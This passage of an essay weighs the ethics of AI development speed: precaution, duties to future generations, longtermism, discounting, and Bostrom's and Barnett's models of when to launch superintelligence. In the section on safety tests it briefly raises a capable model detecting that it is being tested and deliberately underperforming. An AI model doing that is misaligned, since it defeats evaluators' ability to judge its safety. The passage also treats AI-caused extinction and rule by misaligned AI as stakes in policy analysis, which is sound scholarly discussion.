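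Gardiner's principle also gives no clear answer if the worst outcome of the cautious option is itself unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty against AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and asks how governments should respond even if there is "only" a 10% chance of extinction. It concedes that the treaty would create some risk of authoritarian rule, but claims that the current path creates more. If a permanent worldwide dictatorship is a realistic result of the treaty, governments have to compare its probability with that of extinction, and the principle was meant to make such comparisons unnecessary.

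Daniel Steel's account in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) fits such cases better. He holds that precautions should be proportional, matching the plausibility and severity of the threat. They must be consistent, so the version of the principle that justifies a measure must not also count against it. Suppose a government adopts a rule to prevent anything that could credibly cause a million deaths. If a ten-year pause could credibly lead to a million deaths from untreated disease, the rule forbids the pause too. The government then needs a different rule, perhaps one that applies only to threats to humanity's survival, or a milder measure, such as a month of safety tests. Precautions must also be efficient, so if two consistent measures would provide the same protection, the government should choose the cheaper one.

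Häggström doubts that tests offer much protection, though they look like the efficient choice. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet after its release. A capable model might detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. The testers also have to run the model before they know whether it is safe to run. Häggström overstates the problem when he calls the procedure, strictly speaking, useless, since tests that caught half of all dangerous models would still halve the risk from releasing them. On Steel's view, a government should therefore require the tests in any case, and add a delay if the remaining risk is serious enough to justify the delay's drawbacks.

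## How much good is owed to future people?

Suppose a country's farmland is slowly sinking into the sea because of natural ground movement. If the government does nothing, people there will have a wellbeing of 40 in 2126, on a scale where a decent life starts at 50. Living citizens inherited a wellbeing of 60 and have raised it to 70. Taxes on AI companies have brought in $100 billion, which the government can spend on its citizens now or on sea walls, new crops and schools for the people of 2126. Every $10 billion it spends on them will raise their wellbeing by 5.

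The government isn't making the land sink, so the duty not to harm doesn't require it to spend anything. What it owes depends on its positive duties, and philosophers disagree about how much these require, with answers ranging from nothing to nearly everything.

### From nothing to the best possible future

On the least demanding view, people must not harm future generations but owe them no help. The government would be free to spend the whole $100 billion on living citizens, though leaving some for future people would be generous. States would also have no duty to develop AI that cures diseases or improves crops for people in 2126. AI developers can still have demanding duties under this view, because it includes duties to take precautions against harm. Someone who believes a model has a 5% chance of killing everyone can oppose its release without thinking anybody owes future people a better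 world.

Sufficiency views hold that people should have enough for a decent life, so they require the government to spend $20 billion to bring the people of 2126 up to 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which there are weighty reasons to ensure people have enough, and the reasons to benefit them further change in weight once they do. Strict defenders say people above 50 are owed nothing more, while milder ones say they still have weaker claims. In AI policy, sufficiency would require that people whose work AI has replaced can still get food, housing and medical care, but not that they receive an equal share of the profits.

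These views face a problem when a government can't bring everyone up to the line. Suppose the line is at 50. A government that tries to maximise the number of people who have enough will raise a thousand people from 49 to 50 before it raises nine hundred from 10 to 45. Meyer would instead give people below the line more weight the worse off they are. Extending that priority to everyone would remove the need for a line, but it could require enormous sacrifices, since there may be a vast number of future people to benefit.

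John Rawls bases his principle of just savings on a thought experiment in which people choose how much each generation should save without knowing which generation they belong to. They pick the rate they would want earlier generations to have followed. Rawls concludes that a society must save until its just institutions are secure, but that justice doesn't require it to make later people richer after that. On this view, if the country's courts and elections would collapse at any wellbeing below 45, the government owes $10 billion. For AI policy, the principle makes it urgent to stop anyone from using AI to seize permanent control of a state, but it doesn't require a country with secure institutions to double its income.

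Rawls adds that people should leave their descendants at least the equivalent of what they received. Giving the people of 2126 as good a start as living citizens had means reaching 60, which would cost $40 billion. Someone who thinks future people should live as well as people do now would aim for 70, which would cost $60 billion. It can be hard to say what counts as equivalent. If AI makes people in 2126 twice as rich but leaves them unable to do skilled work without one company's system, the money may not make up for the lost independence.

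The most demanding view is that people should make the future go as well as possible. If a $10 billion windfall would raise living citizens' wellbeing by only 1, and as many people will live in 2126 as now, all of it should go to the people of 2126, whose wellbeing would reach 90. In AI policy, this view usually leads to a focus on preventing extinction, but it need not. In *Better Futures*, an essay series for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of what it could. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%. Making the future as good as it could be, with the same chance of survival, would raise it to 80%, though MacAskill thinks progress on this is probably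 harder.

### Why Bostrom ranks safety above speed

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how much a utilitarian might think is at stake. Bostrom assumes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean losing about 10¹⁴ potential lives. Bostrom also estimates that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human brain would take at most about 10¹⁷. If minds can run on computers, the supercluster could then support 10³⁸ of them, and each second of delay would mean losing about 10²⁹ potential lives.

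Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though this reasoning seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of that future, whereas reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add an expected ten million years. So a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in 100 million.

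Bostrom's ranking depends on counting potential lives as much as actual ones, and it doesn't imply that every delay is safe. If a ten-year pause in AI development lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million but raised the risk of a war that ended civilisation by two in a million, his reasoning would count against the pause.

### Greaves and MacAskill on high stakes

Bostrom addresses his argument to utilitarians. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) also try to persuade people who accept moral constraints. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of people's actions is their effect on the far future, which begins roughly a century from now.

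Their argument has two premises:

1. When the stakes are very high, a person would not have to break any serious moral constraint, and her own interests give her only a comparatively minor reason to do otherwise, she ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose options that are close to the best in certain decisions, mainly how to spend money on doing good and which career to choose. They argue separately that such options are also close to the best for the far future.

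The first premise is fairly modest. Few people agree with Kant that it is wrong to lie even to save a friend's life, and most accept that people can lose their ordinary freedom to enjoy luxuries during a war. The premise also allows for absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on torture. Greaves and MacAskill deny that strong longtermism would have justified the guillotine, partly because France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

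The second premise depends on how much good people can do. As a benchmark, Greaves and MacAskill use bed nets that protect against malaria, which save about one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century. They estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000.

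The value of lowering the risk depends on how many people a catastrophe would prevent from existing. The most cautious of the three estimates is 10¹⁴ future lives, based on humanity staying on Earth for a million years with ten billion lives per century. On that estimate, each $100 spent on lowering the risk does as much good as saving 100 lives, or 4,000 times as much as $100 spent on the nets. On the main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, it does as much good as saving a trillion lives.

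People who don't think it matters whether happy people come into existence can reject these figures. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI could also lead to a permanent dictatorship, or to rule by AI systems with bad goals, and that vast numbers of people could live badly as a result. Preventing that would improve the lives of a large future population, and on most theories this is a benefit even if it also changes which people exist.

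Greaves and MacAskill say the argument depends on how little money goes to the far future, and they are unsure whether it would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, distinguish the claim that a few neglected projects are extremely valuable from the claim that the far future should guide nearly every choice. The standard arguments support only the first, narrower claim. A government could accept that claim, spend several billion dollars on AI safety and biosecurity, and decide its school and pension policies much as before.

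### Curran on tiny chances

Emma Curran objects that the benefits to individuals are too small. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) starts from the idea, which Scanlon shares, that many small complaints cannot outweigh one large one.

She then imagines a philanthropist called Arthur, who can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, each of whom has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives in expectation, but it would improve each person's chance of survival by only one in two million. If we must compare people's complaints one by one, Arthur should save the patients.

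Some philosophers let smaller complaints add up to outweigh a larger one, as long as each is not too small by comparison. For example, ten people facing paralysis might together outweigh one person facing death. Curran argues that this view still doesn't favor the research over saving the patients. In one example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road. He must cross and help, despite a tiny chance that a car will kill him. If that risk to himself doesn't excuse him, then in Curran's view, tiny risks to other people don't count against saving the patients either.

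A catastrophe would have many victims with very strong complaints. But even when comparing complaints after the outcome is known, Curran gives each possible victim's complaint only one two-millionth of its full weight, because the 100 million people would all die in the same catastrophe and the research would almost certainly not affect whether it happened. If their risks were independent, Arthur could expect the research to save about 50 people, and comparing complaints after the outcome is known might favour it.

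Greaves and MacAskill reply that this kind of reasoning would also rule out some plausible duties. A British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could make only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, yet he may have been obliged to fight. But they concede that their examples don't involve leaving identified people to die, as Arthur would have to. Karri Heikkinen traces the conflict to their premise about high stakes and thinks longtermists should argue directly against limits on adding up complaints instead of trying to accommodate those limits.

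Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, considers a more troubling case, in which a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. The government can either protect them or pay for an expensive treatment that will save one man, Donald. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but her reasoning seems to favour Donald. She replies that a government running many such projects can be confident that some of them will save lives, and that well-designed buildings and evacuation plans work reliably. She doubts that anyone can say the same of attempts to steer the distant future. Her reply helps, but as she recognises, a useless project could then qualify because it belongs to a programme that saves lives overall.

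Her objection is also weaker when the threat from AI is near. Suppose a treaty would cut everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4%. Each living person would avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of death, and it is much less clear that Harry would have to cross a road that dangerous. Living people's complaints might therefore add up and count against Donald's. The treaty would then be justified mainly by its benefits to people alive today, not by the size of the far future.

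### Is the best outcome a duty?

Charlotte Unruh argues that high stakes alone do not create a duty to make the future go best (*Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, in *Essays on Longtermism*, ed. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). On her hybrid account, never existing harms nobody, so the trillions of lives in longtermist calculations are mostly benefits that someone could provide. A duty to provide as many of these benefits as possible would need a defence beyond the size of the total.

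*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers that good people want to act well, not just to fulfill their duties. They can have decisive reasons to do the most good even if nobody would call it a duty, and can act out of concern for the individuals who will benefit. This is a good reply for someone choosing a career, but it is less helpful to a government that wants to tax its citizens to benefit people in the year 3000, because the government has to explain why citizens must pay, not just why paying would be admirable.

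Mogensen raises a related doubt, which Southan summarises. Because of the non-identity problem, a policy that causes happier people to be born in place of others may be best without being obligatory. Greaves and MacAskill reply that climate policy also changes who is born, and that governments clearly ought to limit climate change. But governments could have other reasons to do so, including the rights of future people and the harm to children already alive.

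The demands also fall on people other than those who give up money. Critics of utilitarianism have usually complained that it would require people in rich countries to give most of their income to the very poor. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen argues that utilitarianism seems instead to direct that money toward the long-term future, and that this overrides any obligation to help people in need today. A donor might have to spend $4,000 on AI research instead of on nets that would save a child from malaria.

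Greaves and MacAskill answer that even if morality limits how much anyone must give up, rich societies are far from that limit. That is probably true, but it doesn't help the child. Sufficiency views handle this conflict better, because the child is far below any plausible threshold, while many of the future people might be well above it.

### Can anyone tell what will help?

Another objection is that nobody knows how their actions will affect people thousands of years from now. Greaves and MacAskill accept the Paralysis Argument's premise that trivial choices have unpredictable effects on who is born, but they think these effects cancel out when people compare expected values. AI safety research is different because it has an intended effect, and they think it is more likely to succeed than to backfire.

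We have some reason to doubt that we know how to help the distant future. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to do so and might have spread Christianity by force, because it would not have occurred to them to promote science. They reply that a decision maker can allow for possibilities she hasn't thought of and still act on her best estimate. This shows that the medieval planners might have been rational, but not that their plans would have done any more good.

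There is a serious possibility that AI policies will backfire. A technique that makes models easier to control also makes them more useful, so it could speed up the development of dangerous ones. Suppose $1 billion of research prevented 1% of catastrophes but caused others equal to 0.9% of the original number. On the most cautious estimate of the future's size, each $100 would still do as much good as saving ten lives. But if nobody can tell whether the research would prevent more catastrophes than it caused, even an enormous future gives no reason to fund it.

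Another worry is that the argument relies on tiny probabilities of huge benefits. Suppose someone can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. Gambling would save a thousand times as many people in expectation, but the thousand would almost certainly die without anyone else being saved. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They point out that people sensibly wear seat belts to reduce a one-in-a-million risk, and that $1 billion of AI safety spending might have a one-in-100,000 chance of making a difference. A person who gives $10,000 may change the odds by only one in ten billion, so the argument is more convincing for governments than for individual donors.

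### What discounting does to the future

Economists often give later benefits less weight than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit 100 years from now counts for about 5% of its value (1/1.03¹⁰⁰). If a government applied this rate to lives, one death today would count as much as 19 deaths 100 years from now, or about 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now.

Whether this is reasonable depends on why the government discounts. Frank Ramsey's 1920s work on saving led to a standard formula, *r* = *δ* + *ηg*, where *r* is the discount rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. The remaining term, *δ*, often called pure time preference, gives later wellbeing less weight just because it comes later. If consumption grows by 2% a year and *η* is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% even if *δ* is zero.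 A government can therefore discount money at 3% while caring equally about everyone. But growth doesn't justify discounting deaths at the same rate, because dying is no less bad for richer people.

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument. Most moral philosophers reject pure time preference, as did Ramsey and Rawls. Economists are more divided. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of economists who specialise in discounting agreed that the rate should be zero. It is hard to see why a child's cut from broken glass should matter less because it happens in 2126. Even if people are entitled to favour their contemporaries as they favour their own children, few parents think their child's life is worth millions of strangers' lives.

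Uncertainty is a better reason to give later benefits less weight. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year for reasons nobody can change, there is about a 90% chance that anyone will be alive in 2126 to benefit from a project meant to help them. The lower weight reflects the chance that the benefit never arrives, and doesn't imply that the people who would receive it matter less.

A continuing risk of extinction also reduces the number of future people we can expect. David Thorstad has argued that longtermists overestimate the value of reducing one century's risk if later centuries will be dangerous too. If every century carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity can expect about ten more centuries, or 100 billion lives at ten billion per century. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, each $100 would then do as much good as saving 0.1 lives. That is still four times as much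 good as the nets do, but no longer thousands of times, and a modest error in the estimates could reverse the ranking. The case for strong longtermism therefore depends on humanity becoming much safer after this century, as well as on a pure time preference of about zero.

### Leaving burdens and leaving benefits

Psychologists have tested whether people treat harming their successors differently from failing to benefit them. In *Leaving a Legacy* (2010), Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, Harris Sondak and Adam Galinsky reported six experiments on how people allocate benefits and burdens between themselves and later generations. Participants were more generous to their successors when allocating burdens than when allocating benefits. They also worried more about their legacy, felt more guilt and shame, and felt more responsible for later generations.

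This fits the harm-benefit asymmetry, but it doesn't show that the asymmetry is correct or how much extra weight harms should have. It may also make people's judgements sensitive to wording. A minister seeking money for AI safety may win more support by warning voters that they could leave their grandchildren in danger than by promising those grandchildren a better world, even if the policy is the same.

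*Cooperating with the Future*, published in 2014 by Oliver Hauser, David Rand, Alexander Peysakhovich and Martin Nowak, tested whether people would take less for themselves to benefit their successors. Groups of five shared a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took no more than half, the pool refilled for the next group. Otherwise, the next group got nothing. Most players held back, but a minority took so much that the pool almost always ran out within a few generations. When the players voted on how much to take and everyone received the median amount, the groups consistently preserved the pool, though voting worked only if it bound every player.

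## Does delaying beneficial AI wrong people alive now?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease or old age. If advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, then waiting for it to become safer would mean that some people alive today die who could have been saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people alive now stand to gain so much from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, that even a high risk of catastrophe may be worth accepting. The conclusion is surprising because he argued in *Astronomical Waste* that safety matters more than speed. It follows largely from his decision to count only people who already exist.

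### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to a risky operation for a fatal heart condition. Someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, but a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease. Likewise, everyone alive today will eventually die unless medicine improves dramatically.

His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch goes well, Bostrom assumes that new medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. Where *x* is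 the probability of that, launching raises life expectancy if

1,400 × (1 − *x*) > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If superintelligence would give people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If it would add only five years to the original 40, the limit is 11%. The argument therefore depends heavily on AI slowing or reversing ageing, not just curing some diseases.

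The calculation also treats a year of life the launch takes away as no worse than one it fails to add. Anyone who accepts the harm-benefit asymmetry will disagree. If lost years count six times as much as added ones, the limit falls from 97% to 85% in the optimistic case and from 33% to about 8% in the modest one.

Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. The same calculation then favours a launch that is certain to kill 96% of people, as long as the other 4% live for 1,400 years. If nobody knew who would survive, everyone's life expectancy would rise, but almost nobody would think this made the killing permissible. As in Kamm's ambulance case, better prospects for everyone don't seem to justify the launch.

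### How long to wait

In practice, governments and companies can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's next model weighs the falling risk of catastrophe against the deaths that occur in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But each person in the model has a 2.5% chance (1/40) of dying in any year before the launch, and those who die would have had an 80% chance of surviving the launch. Waiting a year therefore also takes about 2 points off each person's chance of living through the launch, so the best delay is only about eight months.

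In general, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r* + *ρ*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk, and *ρ* is a discount rate on later years of life. With a tenth of the risk disappearing each year and no discounting, this comes to 18.6%. If the risk starts at 50%, reaching that level takes 9.4 years. Faster research lowers the acceptable risk because each month of waiting buys more safety.

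Discounting usually favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of centuries of extra life but hardly affects the value of the next few years, which a failed launch would take away. The table gives some of Bostrom's results without discounting and with discounting at 3%.

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | None | None |
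| 1% | 50% | None | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 5% | None | None |
| 10% | 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 5% | 6.8 months | 7.5 months |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |

If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead favour speed, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

The model overstates the harm of short delays, though. At a death rate of 2.5%, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die each year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.78%. An average of 40 years left to live doesn't mean that one person in forty dies each year, because most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. Putting 0.78% into Bostrom's formula, with a 20% initial risk falling by a tenth a year, lengthens the best delay from eight months to about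 eleven years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the case for haste is much weaker than it appears from the table.

Bostrom also considers when a delay would do the most good. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch, and then to slow down as they run out of easy problems. In one scenario, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five years after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and reduces the risk to roughly 10%. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards advanced AI and then be ready to pause before using it widely.

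He then adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. The best policy is to launch sooner if the system passes and later if it fails. In one scenario where nobody knows the initial risk, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Even the best policy therefore carries roughly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, which the model justifies by the prospect of 1,400 years of life.

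A late pause may also be hard to arrange. Bostrom finds it easiest to support a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions, but he thinks current leads amount to a few months at most. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that must keep risk below a ceiling and finish its pause before rivals catch up. In one of its scenarios, the developer would need 35.5 months of safety research even if it paused immediately, but its lead allows only 12. Governments could arrange a longer pause, but Bostrom warns that a ban might drive research into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

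### Jones on growth and extinction

The benefits Bostrom considers come mostly from longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in which the main benefit is wealth. As Bostrom summarises it, a utilitarian planner chooses how long to run an AI system that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer.

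Suppose the AI makes people 10% richer each year and has a 1% annual chance of killing everyone. The planner can switch it off at any time, and people then keep their gains. Suppose a year of life is initially worth six times a person's annual spending. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a total extinction risk of 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

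The tolerable risk of extinction rises greatly if the AI also makes people live longer, because extra years of life remain valuable to people who already have plenty of money, while a second car is worth less than the first. This supports Bostrom's focus on medicine. It also suggests that a duty to make comfortable people better off is a poor reason to risk extinction, and that a duty to protect people from disease could be a better one.

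### Counting humanity's future

Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work. His simplest model is easy to extend to include them, though the extension here is ours and not his. Suppose humanity's survival is worth a further *F* years of life per living person, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. Never launching is then worth 40 + *F* for each person, and launching is worth (1 − *x*)(1,400 + *F*). Launching is better only if

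*x* < 1,360 / (1,400 + *F*).

When *F* is zero, this gives Bostrom's limit of 97%. When *F* is 1,400, so that humanity's survival matters as much as everyone's own very long life, the limit is about 49%. When *F* is 100,000, it is 1.3%. An *F* of 100,000 means 100,000 years for each of 8 billion people, which a population of ten billion would live through in only 80,000 years.

The extension affects delays even more. About 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, and each would lose nearly 1,400 years of life if the later launch went well. Subtracting the extra decade that everyone else would have before the launch leaves an average loss of about 100 years per living person. The last column below gives the reduction in extinction risk that would offset this loss, assuming the risk at launch is fairly low.

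| Value of humanity's survival per living person (*F*) | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Reduction in risk needed to justify a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 97% | About 7 percentage points |
| 1,400 years | 49% | About 3.5 points |
| 100,000 years | 1.3% | About 0.1 points |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.14% | About 0.01 points |

If launching today carries a 5% risk, and only living people's own years count, a ten-year delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk entirely. If *F* is 100,000, the delay is worthwhile even if it lowers the risk only from 5% to 4.9%.

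The value of *F* can come from the concerns of living people as well as from an impersonal view. Living people may care about their descendants, or about work that will lose its point if nobody comes after them, as Scheffler argues. But these concerns probably don't justify a value as high as 100,000, and a person-affecting view that ignores the unborn would need some other reason to set *F* that high.

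Bostrom could reply that humanity might also die out without superintelligence, from a war or an engineered pandemic. If there is a 5% chance of this and superintelligence would remove that risk, the highest acceptable risk with *F* at 100,000 rises from 1.3% to about 6.3%. When *F* is very large, the highest acceptable risk is close to 5%, so launching makes sense only if superintelligence is less dangerous than the threats it would remove. This is a good reason to compare AI with other dangers, but it doesn't justify accepting a risk anywhere near 97%.

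### Barnett's case for acceleration

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) defends faster progress mainly because it would bring people alive today better medicine and greater prosperity. He thinks the effects of AI policy over billions of years are too uncertain to guide decisions. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in thirty years, and few people would support a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would prove beneficial in a billion years.

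Barnett would support a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. He says a decade of delay would lead to the deaths of nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved. That figure is too high, because at 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years. This total includes deaths from accidents and violence, and AI could prevent all of them only if it began doing so immediately.

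The correction doesn't change Barnett's verdict if every death counts the same. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, far fewer than 620 million. But his verdict depends on how much longer AI lets the people it saves live. If AI doesn't stop ageing but gives each person it saves ten more years on average, reaching half of the 620 million in time would add 3.1 billion years of life. A 1% chance of killing everyone means an expected loss of 3.2 billion years, at 40 years per person, so the gain and the loss are about even. Barnett told a reader that medical progress depends on factories, equipment and delivery as well as research, which makes it unlikely that AI would reach all 620 million people within a decade.

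Barnett also argues that the standard case for caution misunderstands extinction from AI. If an asteroid killed everyone, there might never be another civilisation, whereas AI systems that killed everyone might build their own and spread through the galaxy. He thinks extinction from AI would be a terrible loss for the eight billion people killed, but not the loss of all future value. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he suggests that future AI systems might create as much moral value as humans, or more.

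In the extended model, if AI successors would preserve a share *s* of the future's value, the highest acceptable risk is 1,360 / (1,400 + (1 − *s*)*F*). If *s* is 1, this is 97% again, however large *F* is. But if *F* is 100,000, the limit is only 12% if the successors would preserve 90% of the value on average, and 2.6% if they would preserve 50%. Barnett would therefore have to be very confident in the successors. They might not be conscious, they might be conscious but miserable, or they might fill the galaxy with things that nobody has reason to value. He replies that there is no good reason to think only biological beings can have morally valuable lives. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that AI systems that would kill eight billion people would create good lives.

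Barnett's more practical argument is that technologies usually become safer through use. Engineers improved aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia by seeing what went wrong and fixing it, and he thinks the same is happening with AI models. He considers the risk of extinction very low and doubts that delay would reduce it much. His argument is reasonable for failures that people can survive, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI system that killed everyone. Experience with today's models could still help to prevent such a disaster, so the argument supports releasing models whose failures would be limited more than it supports rushing towards superintelligence.

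### Häggström on preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom has chosen a narrow question whose answer favours recklessness. Bostrom mentions in his paper that he leaves out future generations, so he can always say that he is only exploring one perspective. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the rest for a future that may never come.

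Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's model represents what living people want. The model counts their years of life and how good those years are, but many people also want humanity to continue. Häggström expects that most ordinary people, if offered a chance to live to 1,000 in return for a risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, would reject even a 1% risk. Overruling them for their own good would be paternalistic. He cites no survey, and people with a terminal illness might well answer differently, but he is probably right that most people are more cautious than the people in Bostrom's model. Bostrom allows for the diminishing value of extra years, but with the setting he uses, and ignoring discounting, someone would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan.

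People also have different amounts to lose. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with eight years left would gain years on average from a launch with any risk of death below 71%, while the limit for a 20-year-old with 60 years left is 25%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor tend to have less to lose. He answers the objection that the old have already had a full life by arguing that extra years at 80 seem less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

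A patient can decide for herself whether to risk heart surgery, but if superintelligence is built because 80-year-olds want it, 20-year-olds have to take the risk too. Häggström therefore wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds it, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

A supporter of acceleration might answer that nobody has asked the sick whether they consent to a delay. But although people need a stranger's consent before exposing him to a serious risk, they don't usually need it before declining to help him. Like the case for precaution, this reply is stronger when a company chooses to wait than when a government forces it to.

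### Is blocking a rescue a way of doing harm?

Barnett says delay would impose "massive, concrete harms on people alive today". If banning a medical AI system harms the patients it would have saved, a government needs a much stronger justification for banning the system than for refusing to fund it.

The closest cases in the philosophical literature involve taking away protection that someone already has, as when an enemy pulls away a firefighter's net. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan (1993) asks who provided the protection and whether it still needed the provider's help. By this test, an enemy who sneaks into a hospital and switches off a respirator kills the patient, but a doctor who switches it off with official approval lets the patient die. A firefighter who moves his own net to save two people from another building also lets the person above it die.

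These cases differ in motive as well as in who provided the help. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard keeps the motive the same by imagining a man who saves his wife from a fire by moving a net that someone else is about to land on. If the net is his own, he allows that person to die, which seems permissible, but if it belongs to that person, he does harm, which seems wrong. Woollard concludes that removing a barrier counts as doing harm if the barrier belongs to the victim.

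Banning an AI system that nobody has built is more like stopping somebody from bringing a net to the fire than like taking away protection people already have. Woollard notes that Timothy Hall and Matthew Hanser, like Barry and Øverland, put such cases in a category of their own. Others ask who has a claim to the thing that would have saved the victim. On that approach, patients have a weak complaint about a cure that doesn't exist and nobody has promised them, and a much stronger one if the government cuts them off from a treatment they already have.

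Preventing a rescue still seems worse than not helping. Suppose a swimmer is about to save a drowning man and a police officer holds her back for no good reason. The officer does something much worse than a bystander who stays on the beach. But the judgement changes if the rescue would endanger someone else. Suppose a police officer stops the jeep in Foot's example before it runs over the trapped man. The five people waiting for rescue will drown, but the officer does not wrong them. They had a claim to be rescued, but not in a way that killed someone.

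The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. A sick person can complain if a government blocks a cure without good reason, but has no right to a cure that exposes eight billion other people to a serious risk of death. If that risk is 5%, a government that delays launching a system while researchers make it safer is probably more like the officer who stops the jeep than the one who holds back the swimmer, even though many patients will die during the delay.

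Whether delaying AI wrongs people alive now depends partly on how large the risk is and whether the delay reduces it. Ambulances sometimes hit pedestrians, but police who stopped every ambulance for that reason would wrong the patients inside. A ban on superintelligence would similarly wrong people if the danger were tiny, or if the ban merely moved the work to a more reckless country. The government also has to keep checking whether a ban is still justified, because one that was justified when nobody knew how to control a system could become wrongful once researchers had learned to control it.

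Even if a justified ban only allows people to die, their deaths still count against it. McMahan, discussing killing one person to save two, doubts that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than all the good in a whole human life. The distinction between doing and allowing can explain why a government may choose the safer course, but 620 million deaths still matter. Governments that delay AI for safety have good reason to spend more on other medical research and to let people use AI tools without the same danger.

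### A tool that already works

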